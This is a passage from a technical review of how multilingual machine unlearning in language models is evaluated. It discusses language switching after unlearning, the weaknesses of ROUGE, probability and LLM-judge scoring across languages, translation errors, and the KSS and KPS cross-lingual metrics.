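| 1.0 | 96 | 0.03 | 0.94 |

Between the lowest and highest weights, the share of replies still in Korean fell from 34% to 4%, and ROUGE-L fell from 0.33 to 0.03. The share of correct answers hardly changed, so ROUGE was measuring almost nothing except the language of the replies.

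### When it happens, and why

Hwang and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and other training data. Llama 3.1 learned the facts in English, German, Hindi, Spanish and Thai instead of the original five languages.

| Model | Learned the facts in | Unlearned in | Average N-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | five languages | English | 0.27 |
| Qwen2 | five languages | English | 79.14 |
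| Llama 3.1 | five languages | English | 21.84 |
| Qwen2 | five languages | all five | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 | five languages | all five | 0.49 |
| Qwen2 | English | English | at most 0.13 (English questions only) |

Llama 3.1's average obscures large differences between languages. The model scored 99.14 on English questions (which it mostly answered in Spanish), 9.36 on German questions, and below 1 on questions in the other three languages.

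Hwang and colleagues propose that the model switches languages because unlearning in English penalises the English words of an answer. A model that closely associates those words with their Chinese equivalents can reduce the penalty by giving the same answer in Chinese. A model without these associations, such as Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English, has to move the probability to other English words.

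A model's probabilities for all possible replies add up to one, so when unlearning makes one reply less likely, the others together become more likely. Suppose a model gives the right answer in English a probability of 0.90, the right answer in Chinese 0.06, and all other replies combined 0.04. If unlearning cuts the English answer to 0.01 and the remaining replies keep their probabilities relative to each other, the Chinese answer rises to 0.59 and becomes the most likely reply.

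Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, observed something similar within English. They sampled replies from a small Llama model, sorted them by probability, and then tracked them as the model unlearned part of TOFU. As gradient ascent and NPO made the target answers less likely, the replies that had already been likely, mostly rewordings of the target, at first became more likely. They call this the squeezing effect. Under gradient ascent it later faded as the model broke down, but under NPO it persisted. The effect makes it plausible that probability also moves between languages, although they didn't test this.

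Hwang and colleagues' evidence for the hypothesis is suggestive but fairly thin. Their comparison of Qwen2 with Llama 2 fits it. So does the absence of confusion when Qwen2 had learned the facts only in English, since it then had no learned Chinese answer to give instead. The near-zero scores after unlearning in all five languages also fit, because the penalty then covered the Chinese answers too.

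They also compared the models' internal representations of English and the other languages using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score from 0 to 1. Each model had switched to the language that scored closest to English, which was Chinese for Qwen2 (0.90, with German next at 0.87) and Spanish for Llama 3.1 (0.94, with German at 0.93). This evidence covers only two models, and the margins are narrow. The scores also come from each model's first layer, whereas Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning acts mostly in the later layers.

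The hypothesis explains Qwen2's other results less well. A penalty on English answers can explain why the model avoided English, but not why it answered German, Korean and Russian questions in Chinese. The model also switched languages on retained facts, even though gradient difference trained it to answer those in English. These results look more like a general shift towards Chinese than a way of avoiding particular facts. Llama 3.1 fits the hypothesis better because it switched mainly on English questions, though it also switched on retained facts.

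It is also unclear how well Llama 2 serves as a contrast. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) lists both Llama 2 and Llama 3 among the English-centred models that confuse languages especially often in ordinary use, while Hwang and colleagues class Llama 3.1 as multilingual. At the start of this experiment, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 had learned to reproduce the answers almost perfectly in each language, so neither can have been mixing up languages much, and the switching did come from the unlearning. But the models differ in much more than how closely they align their languages.

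Hwang and colleagues could test the hypothesis more directly by tracking the probability of the Chinese answer as the English answer becomes less likely, or by unlearning in Chinese and checking whether Qwen2 then switches to English. *μ²-Bench* comes closest to the first test with a single example, in which the model's most likely next word in a sentence about a fear changed from "wolves" to "lobos" after unlearning.

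### Fourteen questions

The paper doesn't state the size of the forget set, but its scores imply 14 questions. The shares of forget-set answers that are exact matches, or that the judge marked right, are all multiples of 1/14 after rounding: 0.36 is 5/14, 0.43 is 6/14, 0.64 is 9/14 and 0.71 is 10/14. The forget-set examples printed in the paper concern two people, which would fit seven questions each.

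The range from 36% to 64% is the difference between five and nine right answers out of 14. A gap that large between two groups of this size would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so the results can't show whether Qwen2 forgot more in Russian than in Korean. The evidence for the language switch is much stronger because it covers all 280 questions in each language.

Hwang and colleagues also don't report a retain-only model, which matters because several of the facts are easy to guess. The possible values include two genders, three religions, three levels of education and ten countries. Random guesses from the full lists would be right about 20% of the time. Qwen2's average of 50% on the forget set is therefore well short of complete forgetting, but its 36% in Russian is weak evidence that anything survived, because that is five correct answers and guessing would give about three.

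They tested only two unlearning methods, which gave nearly identical results. Both may have been applied very lightly. If the forget set has 14 English questions, it fits in one training batch of 28, so four passes of gradient ascent update the model only four times. Stronger unlearning might have removed more, or it might have broken the model. The models were also small, with seven or eight billion parameters. *μ²-Bench* extends the finding a little, since its mixed-language replies came from Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, after NPO.

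Those replies also weaken the case for the obvious remedy, unlearning in multiple languages. In the 2025 experiments, unlearning in all five languages stopped the switching, but the paper gives no forget scores for those runs, so they don't show that the models forgot more. In *μ²-Bench*, the model unlearned the facts in all four languages it had learned them in, yet some replies still switched to Spanish, which wasn't one of the four. Most of the examples the paper prints are correct, such as "profesora" for a mother who is a teacher, but some are wrong. As Hwang and colleagues point out, a developer also rarely knows which languages a model has memorised someone's details in.

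### The case for scoring meaning

ROUGE can also overstate how much a model remembers. Llama 2 kept to the language of the question, and its ROUGE scores on the forget set were between 0.87 and 0.91 in every language except Chinese, although the judge found only 43% to 64% of the answers right. The wrong answers followed the right template but filled in the wrong fact. A developer comparing the two models by ROUGE would conclude that Qwen2 had forgotten nearly everything and Llama 2 almost nothing. When judged by meaning, Qwen2 averaged 50% right and Llama 2 averaged 58%, a difference of about one question in 14.

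English-only studies report the same two errors, and *Revisiting the Past* (2025) gives examples of both. Li and colleagues asked a model that had unlearned part of TOFU what language an invented author writes in. The reply, "She mainly writes in English", revealed what the model should have forgotten, but its ROUGE-L was only 0.20. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) compared ROUGE-L with human judgements of 360 replies and found poor agreement, whereas a language-model judge agreed closely with people. Replacing ROUGE with the judge also changed the ranking of unlearning methods on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people.

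Answer probability also depends on the reference wording, and it can mislead just as badly. In *μ²-Bench*, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 each learned facts about 200 invented people in Chinese, Greek, Macedonian and Thai, then unlearned two of the people with gradient difference. Afterwards, the average probability of the reference answers was almost the same for both models, at 45 out of 100 for Gemma and 42 for Qwen2.5. But when the answers were judged by meaning, Gemma still answered 74% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5 only 11%.

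Evaluators can score meaning without asking for answers in other languages. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) kept the question's language fixed and made the model reply in another, which lowered the average ROUGE-L on the forget set from 0.066 to 0.024 in one setting and from 0.042 to 0.020 in another. The paper concludes that letting the model answer in the question's language is the stricter test, because having to answer in another language is an extra obstacle. That may be true of the models it tested, but a drop in ROUGE-L alone can't establish it, since ROUGE-L also falls when a model gives the right answer in unexpected words.

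On Qwen2, the judge's verdicts are more believable than the ROUGE scores. On Llama 2, where few replies were in the wrong language, the judge and exact match differed by at most one forget-set question in any language. Hwang and colleagues also gave the judge pairs of reference answers that had the same content in different languages, and it generally rated them as equivalent. However, these checks used short, template-based answers, and judges make errors on harder material.

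## Errors from translation, word-splitting and automatic judges

A low score in one language may mean that the model forgot more in that language, but it may also mean that the question was badly translated, the scorer split the answer into words incorrectly, or the automatic judge handles the language poorly. Hwang and colleagues ran into several of these problems while building *μ²-Bench*.

The benchmark covers English, German, Indonesian, Afrikaans, Spanish, Latvian, Chinese, Korean, Urdu, Greek, Macedonian and Thai. It has 250 invented people with 20 facts each, such as their mother's job or their biggest fear, for a total of 60,000 question-answer pairs across the 12 languages. A model learns the facts about 200 of the people in four languages, then unlearns those about two, six or ten of them in the same four. Another four languages are used only for testing. The other 50 people are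 left out of training and serve as the unseen items for membership inference.

Hwang and colleagues tested gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and LingTea, the multilingual method that Choi, Min and Choo proposed in 2024. They tuned each method so that the probability of the retained answers stayed at about 90% of its starting value. Their main metrics were the length-normalised probability of the reference answer and the share of replies that GPT-4o-mini judged equivalent to the reference. They also reported PrivLeak, which compares the forget set with the 50 unseen people, and a knowledge separability score, which measures how well a model distinguishes forgotten facts from retained ones. On a general multilingual question-answering test, the unlearned models stayed close to their starting scores.

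The table gives LingTea's results for forgetting six people, before and after unlearning, out of 100.

| Model | Learned and unlearned in | Probability, same languages | Judged right, same languages | Probability, held-out | Judged right, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | English, German, Indonesian, Afrikaans | 100 → 50 | 100 → 92 | 54 → 28 | 80 → 71 |
| Gemma 3 | Chinese, Greek, Macedonian, Thai | 100 → 73 | 100 → 97 | 50 → 40 | 80 → 75 |
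| Qwen2.5 | English, German, Indonesian, Afrikaans | 100 → 17 | 100 → 35 | 47 → 7 | 41 → 16 |
| Qwen2.5 | Chinese, Greek, Macedonian, Thai | 100 → 35 | 100 → 5 | 46 → 17 | 27 → 5 |

LingTea ranked first in 58 of 84 comparisons in the training languages and 72 of 84 in the held-out ones, but even the best method could fail. Gemma still answered more than 90% of the forget-set questions in the languages used to unlearn them. In the last row, Qwen2.5 forgot too much. It got 5% right, while random guesses from the benchmark's lists of possible answers would be right about 10% of the time. Its PrivLeak of +65 in the training languages is also a sign of too much forgetting.

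In the held-out columns, the two models again have similar probabilities but very different accuracy, and here the accuracy gap exists even before unlearning.

The retain-only model learned the retained people in all eight languages of each set-up, but the model to be unlearned had learned them in only four. In the held-out languages, the two models therefore differ in more than the forget set.

Hwang and colleagues also looked for differences by script and by how much training data exists in each language, and found no general pattern. They measured the percentage drop from the starting score without subtracting the retain-only score, which could hide a real pattern or create a false one. For example, in the translated TOFU results of Farashah and colleagues, complete forgetting would count as a 68% drop in Hindi and a 91% drop in English, because the retain-only model scores higher in Hindi.

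### Asking the same question in twelve languages

To keep the translations consistent, Hwang and colleagues drew every fact from a fixed list that included 12 months, 17 jobs and 14 fears. GPT-5.4-mini translated each entry into each language, Google Translate translated it back into English, and GPT-5.4-mini retranslated the entry if the meaning had changed. The researchers also wrote an English definition for each entry to prevent errors such as translating the month "March" as a word for walking. They included a glossary of the approved translations and definitions in the prompt with every question-answer pair.

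Some mistakes still reached the human check. One Chinese question asked for Christopher Davis's "biggest fear of death", which gave away the answer. A model could answer that question even after perfect unlearning, so the error would make it seem to have retained more knowledge in Chinese.

The German mistake the paper describes probably arose in the translation back into English, not in the German itself. The back-translation gave Matthew Moore's favourite childhood toy as "the dragon". The German word, *Drachen*, means both dragon and kite (the paper gives the second meaning as "whistle", apparently a slip), and a German reader would take a toy *Drachen* for a kite. The annotators nevertheless had another model reword such sentences until the English was correct.

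Back-translation can therefore favour wording that Google Translate handles well over wording that a German speaker would use. It can also pass a stilted Latvian sentence, because Google Translate may turn it into good English. Native speakers did not check the translations, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that unnatural phrasing may remain.

In their 2025 study, the same group had translated sentence templates and answer values separately and then combined them. This guarantees identical wording for identical facts, but many languages change a word's form to fit the sentence. Inserting "Rossiya" (Russia) into the Russian birthplace template gives "rodilsya v Rossiya", but the correct form is "v Rossii". If a model learns the faulty sentence and later produces the correct one, exact match counts the fact as forgotten. Translating whole sentences with a glossary allows the correct endings.

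*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* ties each translation to both the English question and a structured record of the fact, which contains the relation, the expected answer type and the supporting evidence. In the paper's example of a translation error, "which city" becomes "where". If the question is which city hosted a ceremony and the reference answer is Paris, a model asked "where" could correctly reply "in France" or name the stadium, and the scorer would mark it wrong. The record prevents this by specifying that the answer must be a city.

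A faulty question of this kind lowers the score both before and after unlearning, so a baseline in the same language removes part of the error. Some error remains, because unlearning may change which of several acceptable answers the model selects.

The benchmark has 72,000 questions and answers in ten languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro translated them and checked its own back-translations, and GPT-5.5 then reviewed every item because Gemini might miss the kinds of errors it tends to make. Bilingual reviewers then checked 2,000 translated items and passed all of them, so the overall error rate is probably below about 0.15%. If the sample was spread evenly over the nine translated languages, each got about 220 checks, which can only rule out error rates above about 1.4% for each language. Only one person checked each item, so we don't know how often two reviewers would agree.

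Human translation and review would be the natural standard for these methods, but it is expensive. Bronec and Helcl plan a human-validated dataset, starting with about 1,000 items per language, in languages including Czech, Slovak, Norwegian and Greek. They would still use machine translation for some languages, with people reviewing the output. They have published no results yet. They also note that Farashah and colleagues translated TOFU with Google's translation service, so translation errors may account for some differences between languages in that study.

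### Names in another script

The names in *μ²-Bench* come from an English name generator, and its printed examples keep them in Latin letters, even in a Chinese sentence. Hwang and colleagues did the same in 2025 because a model might not recognise different spellings of a name as the same person.

Leaving names in their original spelling makes the experiment cleaner but less realistic. Someone writing in Korean or Urdu would usually spell a foreign name in that script. Latvian uses Latin letters but respells foreign names by sound and adds case endings, whereas the benchmark's Latvian answers leave "Terrance Costa" unchanged. A model that has unlearned Terrance Costa under the original spelling might still answer questions about him under a Korean one, and these tests wouldn't detect it.

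Keeping the name constant also puts the same string of letters in every question about a person. This may help both facts and unlearning spread between languages, so transfer could look stronger than it would with respelt names. Nobody has measured the size of this effect in these benchmarks.

*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* translates or transliterates names according to each language's conventions. This is closer to ordinary use, but the model may then answer wrongly because it doesn't recognise the spelling, rather than because it has unlearned the fact. Asking each question with both the original and the localised spelling, before and after unlearning, would separate the two explanations.

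### How ROUGE finds the words

ROUGE counts matching words, so the software has to split the text into words. By default, Google's widely used rouge-score package converts the text to lower case, replaces everything except the letters a to z and the digits 0 to 9 with spaces, and splits the text at the spaces. This works for English, but it cuts the German word *männlich* (male) into "m" and "nnlich". It also deletes all Thai, Hindi and Russian letters, so a perfect copy of a Thai answer can score zero.

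Names in Latin letters can produce the opposite error. For example, if a Chinese sentence says that Terrance Costa's favourite drink is tea, the default clean-up leaves only "terrance" and "costa". A Chinese reply that names him but says his favourite drink is milk therefore gets a perfect score. Users can give the package a different word-splitter, but they have to know that they need one.

Hwang and colleagues can't have used this default in 2025, because their Llama 2 model scored 1.00 on the retained facts in Chinese and Korean. Their forget-set scores point to a different problem with word-splitting:

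| Llama 2, forget set | Chinese | Korean | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Judged right | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

By ROUGE, the model seems to have forgotten much more in Chinese. By the other two measures, the three languages are the same.

Suppose the scorer splits text at spaces. The Chinese answers contain no spaces, so each one counts as a single word and a wrong answer scores zero. ROUGE then has to equal exact match, as it does here. A wrong Korean answer usually shares two of three words with the reference, or three of four. The scores imply 9 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so if the wrong ones average 0.72,

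ROUGE-L = (9 + 5 × 0.72) / 14 = 0.90

The Russian templates give a similar result.

Thai provides a sharper test, using the Llama 3.1 model from the same study. Each Thai answer template has exactly one space, just before the fact. A wrong answer should therefore match one word out of two and score 0.5:

ROUGE-L = exact match + (1 − exact match) / 2

Across the unlearning settings, the exact-match scores in Thai were 0.50, 0.57, 0.64 and 0.71. The formula predicts ROUGE scores of 0.75, 0.79, 0.82 and 0.86, which match those in the paper. Hwang and colleagues don't describe their word-splitter, so this is an inference, but the Thai figures would be hard to explain otherwise.

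Splitting Chinese into characters would make scores more comparable across languages but not more accurate. In the Chinese sentence for "This person was born in Brazil", six of the eight characters stay the same if the model names Japan instead. With this splitting, the Chinese score would rise to about 0.9, although five of the 14 answers are wrong.

For benchmarks with a fixed list of answers, a simpler check would be to search each reply for the approved translation of the right answer in any of the languages. This would catch the English sentence that ends in "lobos" and the Chinese replies that Qwen2 gave to German questions. The search would have to allow for different word endings and for replies that mention the right answer only to deny it.

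### Probability depends on the number of tokens

Length-normalised probability depends on how the model's tokeniser splits the text, not on spaces. Tokenisers often split the same sentence into more tokens in a language that was rare in their training data.

Suppose an English answer has 10 tokens and its translation has 30. Unlearning has cut the probability of the token that begins the fact to 0.01 in both languages, and the model is certain of every other token. The scores are

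English: 0.01^(1/10) = 0.63

Translation: 0.01^(1/30) = 0.86

The model is equally unlikely to give the right answer in either language, but it seems to have retained more in the translation. Without the normalisation, the two scores in this example would be equal. In practice, however, small uncertainties add up over a long answer and make it look improbable.

It is safest to compare an answer's score with the scores for the same answer in the same language from the model before unlearning and from the retain-only model. Even then, the score may not fall in proportion to the probability of the fact. *μ²-Bench* averages normalised probabilities across languages, although these may be on different scales. Because it has fixed lists of answers, it could also divide the probability of the right answer by the total probability of all the listed answers in the same sentence. This would largely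 cancel out the effect of the shared wording, though answers with different numbers of tokens could still cause some bias.

### How well do judges read other languages?

A language-model judge avoids both problems, but it can be better at some languages than others. The close agreement with people reported in *Unlearning That Lasts* was for English replies. In the 2025 study, the judge's verdicts on Llama 3.1 agreed with exact-match scoring in Hindi and differed by one forget-set question in Spanish and Thai. Those answers were short and followed templates, so the agreement is reassuring only for easy cases.

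Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models as judges on five tasks in 25 languages. They measured how consistently each judge reached the same verdict across languages, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The average was about 0.3, and consistency was especially poor in languages with little training data. If a judge gives conflicting verdicts on equivalent texts, at least one must be wrong, but only human ratings can show which.

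The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government-backed testing bodies, compared automatic judges with human raters in a joint exercise led by Singapore (2025). The testers used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to examine two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They found that the judge's reliability varied, and called for more thorough testing of judge prompts and clearer guidelines for human raters. The exercise tested safeguards against harmful answers, which are often harder to judge than whether an answer gives a particular fact, such as someone's favourite drink. The results are a reason to check judges in each language, but they don't give error rates for unlearning tests.

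*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* leaves judge scores out of its main comparison because a judge's standards may vary with the language. In a supplementary test, the model before unlearning correctly answered 82% of the common-goal forget-set questions in English and an average of 77% in the other nine languages. The gap may be due to the model, the judge or both.

Uneven judges can distort a comparison in either direction. Let r be the true share of right answers, s the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. The reported score is

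reported = s·r + f·(1 − r)

As a made-up example, suppose a judge has s = 0.95 and f = 0.02 in English but s = 0.75 and f = 0.10 in Urdu.

| True share right | Reported in English | Reported in Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 49% |
| 10% | 11% | 17% |

When much of the knowledge remains, the weaker judge makes Urdu look safer than English. When little remains, it makes Urdu look worse. If people label a sample of replies in each language, a developer can estimate s and f and correct the score:

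r = (reported − f) / (s − f)

For the last Urdu figure, which is 16.5% before rounding, this gives (0.165 − 0.10) / 0.65 = 10%. The sample should include replies from unlearned models, because garbled or mixed-language text may cause judging errors that ordinary answers don't. The correction also becomes unstable when s and f are close, which means the judge barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

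Translating every reply into English before judging lets the judge work in the language it probably handles best, with one set of instructions and one reference answer. It also gives credit for a right answer in an unexpected language. But the score then counts the translator's errors as the model's. For example, the German word *Drachen* can mean "kite" or "dragon". If a model correctly answers *Drachen* and the translator writes "dragon", the judge will compare it with the reference answer "kite" and wrongly count the fact as forgotten. A translator may also turn a broken reply into fluent English or guess at a missing word, which makes the model's reply seem better than it was.

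Translation also hides language confusion, so a developer should run N-Mix on the original reply. Judging both the original and the translation would help find doubtful cases, which a speaker of the language could then settle. Some errors would still go unnoticed if the same model translated and judged the reply, because it could misread a word the same way both times.

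## Scoring one fact across all languages: the separability and persistence scores

Better translations and judges make each language's score more accurate, but separate scores can't show whether the same facts survive in each language. Suppose models A and B were each made to unlearn four facts, and each still recalls two of them in English and two in Hindi, so both models score 50% in each language. Model A recalls the same two facts in both languages, so the other two seem to be gone. Model B recalls two in English and the other two in Hindi, so anyone who tries both languages can get all four.

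In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang and colleagues propose two metrics that score each fact across languages instead of scoring each language separately. The Knowledge Separability Score (KSS) averages each fact's results over the languages, then measures how well these averages separate the forget set from the retain set. The Knowledge Persistence Score (KPS) takes the facts a model has forgotten in one language and measures how many of them it still recalls in others.

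### The experiment

The dataset covers 200 invented people, with one question about each of 19 attributes, such as a person's job or commute. It has 3,800 question-answer pairs, translated so that each of ten languages has the full set. Llama 3.1 8B learned all the facts in English, Chinese, German, Russian, Bengali, Hebrew, Tamil and Albanian, then unlearned 1%, 3% or 5% of them (38, 114 or 190 facts) in the same eight languages. Afrikaans and Spanish were held out, so any knowledge of the facts in those two languages had to transfer from the other eight.

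The five unlearning methods were gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a drift penalty, gradient difference, NPO and pruning, which removes neurons that are much more active on the forget set than on the retain set. For the methods that involve training, Hwang and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and chose a checkpoint where the average probability of the retained answers was just above 0.83. The results therefore compare how much each method makes the model forget at a roughly similar level of damage to the retained facts.

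They scored each answer by its length-normalised probability and had GPT-4o-mini judge a machine translation of it into English. The judge had to reject any reply that added a claim not in the reference, so some facts may count as forgotten because the reply included extra claims.

The researchers also tried to make the facts hard to guess. In a pilot, a language model invented the people and made a striking number of them Canadian. A model that had forgotten someone's nationality could then often get it right by guessing the most common one, so for the real dataset the researchers drew attributes at random from long lists. Some questions are still easy. One of the paper's examples asks whether Bryan James smokes or vapes, and the answer is no. Another asks what the motto "Less but better" means to Natasha Decker, which gives away her motto.

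### Calculating KSS

KSS starts with a forgetting score for each fact:

S = 1 − average score of the fact over all languages

The judge scores the answer in each language 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The probability-based version instead uses the length-normalised probability of the reference answer as the score. S is 1 if the model has lost the fact in every language and 0 if it has kept it in all of them.

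Here is an invented example with two forget-set facts and four retained ones.

| Fact | Set | English | German | Spanish | Hindi | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forget | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 1.00 |
| 2 | Forget | wrong | right | right | wrong | 0.50 |
| 3 | Retain | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | 0.75 |
| 4 | Retain | right | right | right | wrong | 0.25 |
| 5 | Retain | right | right | right | right | 0.00 |
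| 6 | Retain | right | right | right | right | 0.00 |

A fact counts as forgotten if its S is above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of forget-set facts above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of retained facts above it. Plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and KSS-ROC is the area under it. Like the AUC in membership inference, KSS-ROC is the chance that a random forget-set fact has a higher S than a random retained fact, counting ties as half. The example has two forget-set facts and four retained facts, which make eight pairs. Fact 1 has a higher S than all four retained facts and fact 2 has a higher S than three, so KSS-ROC is 7/8, or 0.875.

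KSS-PR uses precision in place of the false positive rate:

precision = forget-set facts above the threshold / all facts above the threshold

KSS-PR is the area under the curve of precision against the true positive rate (recall). A common way to calculate it is to rank the facts by S and average the precision at each forget-set fact. Fact 1 ranks first, with a precision of 1/1, and fact 2 ranks third, with a precision of 2/3, so KSS-PR is 0.83.

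The two scores have different chance levels. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that a random ranking gets an ROC area of 0.5, but its precision-recall area equals the share of positives in the data. The chance level for KSS-PR is therefore 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05, depending on the size of the forget set. Before unlearning, the model's probability-based scores were close to these levels, as expected for a model that has learned both sets equally well.

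### Calculating KPS

KPS uses only the judge's verdicts on the forget set. For two languages, the persistence from the first to the second is

persistence = facts forgotten in the first language but answered in the second / facts forgotten in the first language

Suppose the forget set has ten facts. After unlearning, the model fails on eight of them in German but still answers two of those eight in Spanish. The persistence from German to Spanish is 2/8, or 0.25, where lower is better.

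The order of the languages matters. If the model answers the remaining two facts in both languages, it has forgotten six facts in Spanish and can't answer any of those six in German, so the persistence from Spanish to German is 0.

KPS is the average persistence from one language to a group of others. If the model answers none of the eight facts in Afrikaans, the KPS from German to the two held-out languages is (0.25 + 0)/2, or 0.125. KPS also separates models A and B, since from English to Hindi it is 0 for A and 1 for B.

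### Results for separability

The table gives the probability-based scores for forgetting 1% of the facts.

| Method | KSS-ROC, training languages | KSS-ROC, held-out | KSS-PR, training languages | KSS-PR, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Gradient difference | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Gradient ascent with drift penalty | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
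| NPO | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Pruning | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The best KSS-ROC was 0.99 in the training languages and 0.76 in the held-out languages, but these scores come from different methods. NPO's score dropped from 0.99 to 0.70.

In the training languages, pruning scored as well as gradient difference on KSS-ROC but far lower on KSS-PR. When Hwang and colleagues plotted the forgetting scores, they found that pruning had also given high scores to many retained facts. Such errors can have little effect on KSS-ROC because the retain set is so large. Suppose the forget set has 38 facts and the retain set has 3,762, and 300 retained facts have a higher S than every forget-set fact while the rest have a lower one. KSS-ROC is still 0.92, because those 300 are only 8% of the retained facts. KSS-PR is about 0.06, because the model has lost those 300 more thoroughly than any of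 the 38 facts it was meant to forget.

Hwang and colleagues include KSS-PR because the forget set is much smaller than the retain set, which is also when Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend precision-recall curves. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that imbalance alone is not a good reason to prefer the precision-recall area. They prove that the ROC area counts all false positives equally, while the precision-recall area gives more weight to those with high scores, so the choice should depend on which mistakes matter. In unlearning, KSS-PR gives this extra weight to the retained facts that the model has lost most completely, which makes it useful for detecting damage.

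However, KSS-PR also depends on how many retained facts the benchmark contains. If the example had a tenth as many retained facts and the same 8% outranked the forget set, KSS-ROC would still be 0.92, but KSS-PR would rise from 0.06 to 0.36. Comparing KSS-PR across benchmarks or forget sets of different sizes is therefore risky. In the training languages, pruning's KSS-PR rose from 0.12 to 0.18 as the forget set grew from 1% to 5%, but the chance level also rose, from 0.01 to 0.05.

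The other methods got worse as the forget set grew. NPO's KSS-ROC in the training languages fell from 0.99 to 0.89 and then 0.65, while pruning's fell only from 0.91 to 0.82. At 5%, pruning had the highest KSS-ROC and KSS-PR of the five. Hwang and colleagues used lower learning rates for the larger forget sets (for NPO, about a third of the original rate at 5%). The decline therefore shows only that the model forgot facts less distinctly when the researchers limited the damage to retained facts, not that it can't forget more.

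The 1% test gave similar results on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. NPO's KSS-ROC was 0.99 in the training languages and 0.72 in the held-out ones. Pruning again had a high KSS-ROC in the training languages (0.95) but a low KSS-PR (0.15).

### Results for persistence

These are the average KPS values for Llama 3.1. The starting language is always one of the eight training languages, and the comparison languages are either the other seven or the two held-out ones.

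| Method | To training languages: 1% / 3% / 5% | To held-out languages: 1% / 3% / 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.46 / 0.66 / 0.88 | 0.19 / 0.27 / 0.26 |
| Gradient difference | 0.40 / 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.16 / 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Gradient ascent with drift penalty | 0.19 / 0.58 / 0.68 | 0.05 / 0.23 / 0.23 |
| NPO | 0.15 / 0.37 / 0.31 | 0.10 / 0.12 / 0.15 |
| Pruning | 0.09 / 0.18 / 0.22 | 0.04 / 0.05 / 0.09 |

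Hwang and colleagues conclude that persistence worsens as the forget set grows. For NPO, the average persistence score rises steadily only in the held-out languages, and only slightly. In the training languages, it more than doubles as the forget set grows from 1% to 3%, then falls slightly.

KPS doesn't take the retain set into account, so pruning's low scores don't make it the best method. A model that answered every question with gibberish would have a KPS of 0. KPS also doesn't measure how much a model has forgotten. At 5%, gradient ascent had a KSS-ROC of only 0.66 in the training languages, so it had hardly separated the two sets. Many of the facts the model failed on in one language may have been isolated mistakes, which would explain why it still answered an average of 88% of them in the other languages.

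For all five methods at every size, the KPS from English to the other training languages was lower than the average. With NPO at 1%, it was 0.07, compared with 0.13 to 0.18 from the other languages. A fact that became inaccessible in English was more likely to be inaccessible in the other training languages too, probably because the model retained facts most strongly in English. Testing only in English would therefore miss less here than it did in the translated TOFU experiments, where unlearning was done only in English.

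### How an average hides a leak

Hwang and colleagues designed KSS to assess a fact across all languages at once, but averaging the languages can hide the leaks they wanted to find. Suppose a benchmark covers ten languages and the model answers every retained fact correctly in all of them, so every retained fact has an S of 0. The table shows five possible results for the forget set.

| What happens to the forget-set facts | S of each | KSS-ROC | KPS from one language to the other nine |
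|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten in all ten languages | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| All still answered in Spanish only | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1/9; undefined from Spanish |
| Each still answered in one language, spread evenly over the ten | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1/9 |
| All forgotten in German only | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1 from German; undefined from the others |
| All still answered in every language | 0.0 | 0.5 | undefined |

KSS-ROC is a perfect 1.0 both for a model that has completely forgotten the forget set and for one that still answers every forget-set question in nine languages out of ten. It depends only on the order of the forgetting scores, so any difference between the two sets, however small, counts as perfect separation. KSS-PR is also 1.0 in the first four rows. This weakness is less extreme in real models because they make some mistakes on retained facts, so a slight difference rarely separates the sets completely.

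KSS can even rank models in the wrong order. Model B has an S of 0.5 for each of the four forget-set facts, while model A has an S of 1 for two of them and 0 for the other two. If both models answer every retained question correctly, model B's KSS-ROC is 1.0, but model A's is only 0.75 because its two facts with an S of 0 tie with the retained facts. Model B therefore scores higher, even though it leaks all four facts and model A leaks only two.

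KPS does better on models A and B because it compares only two languages. With ten languages, it also averages over the comparisons. If the model leaks every fact in Spanish but none in the other languages, the persistence from German to Spanish is 1 and the other eight comparisons are 0, so the KPS from German is 1/9, or about 0.11. Someone who saw only that number might think that almost nothing had leaked.

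The KPS from Spanish itself would require dividing by zero, because the model has forgotten nothing in Spanish. The paper doesn't explain what to do in this case. An untitled table in its appendix appears to show the model before unlearning, and some languages in it score 0 against both the training and the held-out languages. The most likely explanation is that the model answered every question correctly in those languages. If so, languages with no forgetting received the best possible score, and the averages include them.

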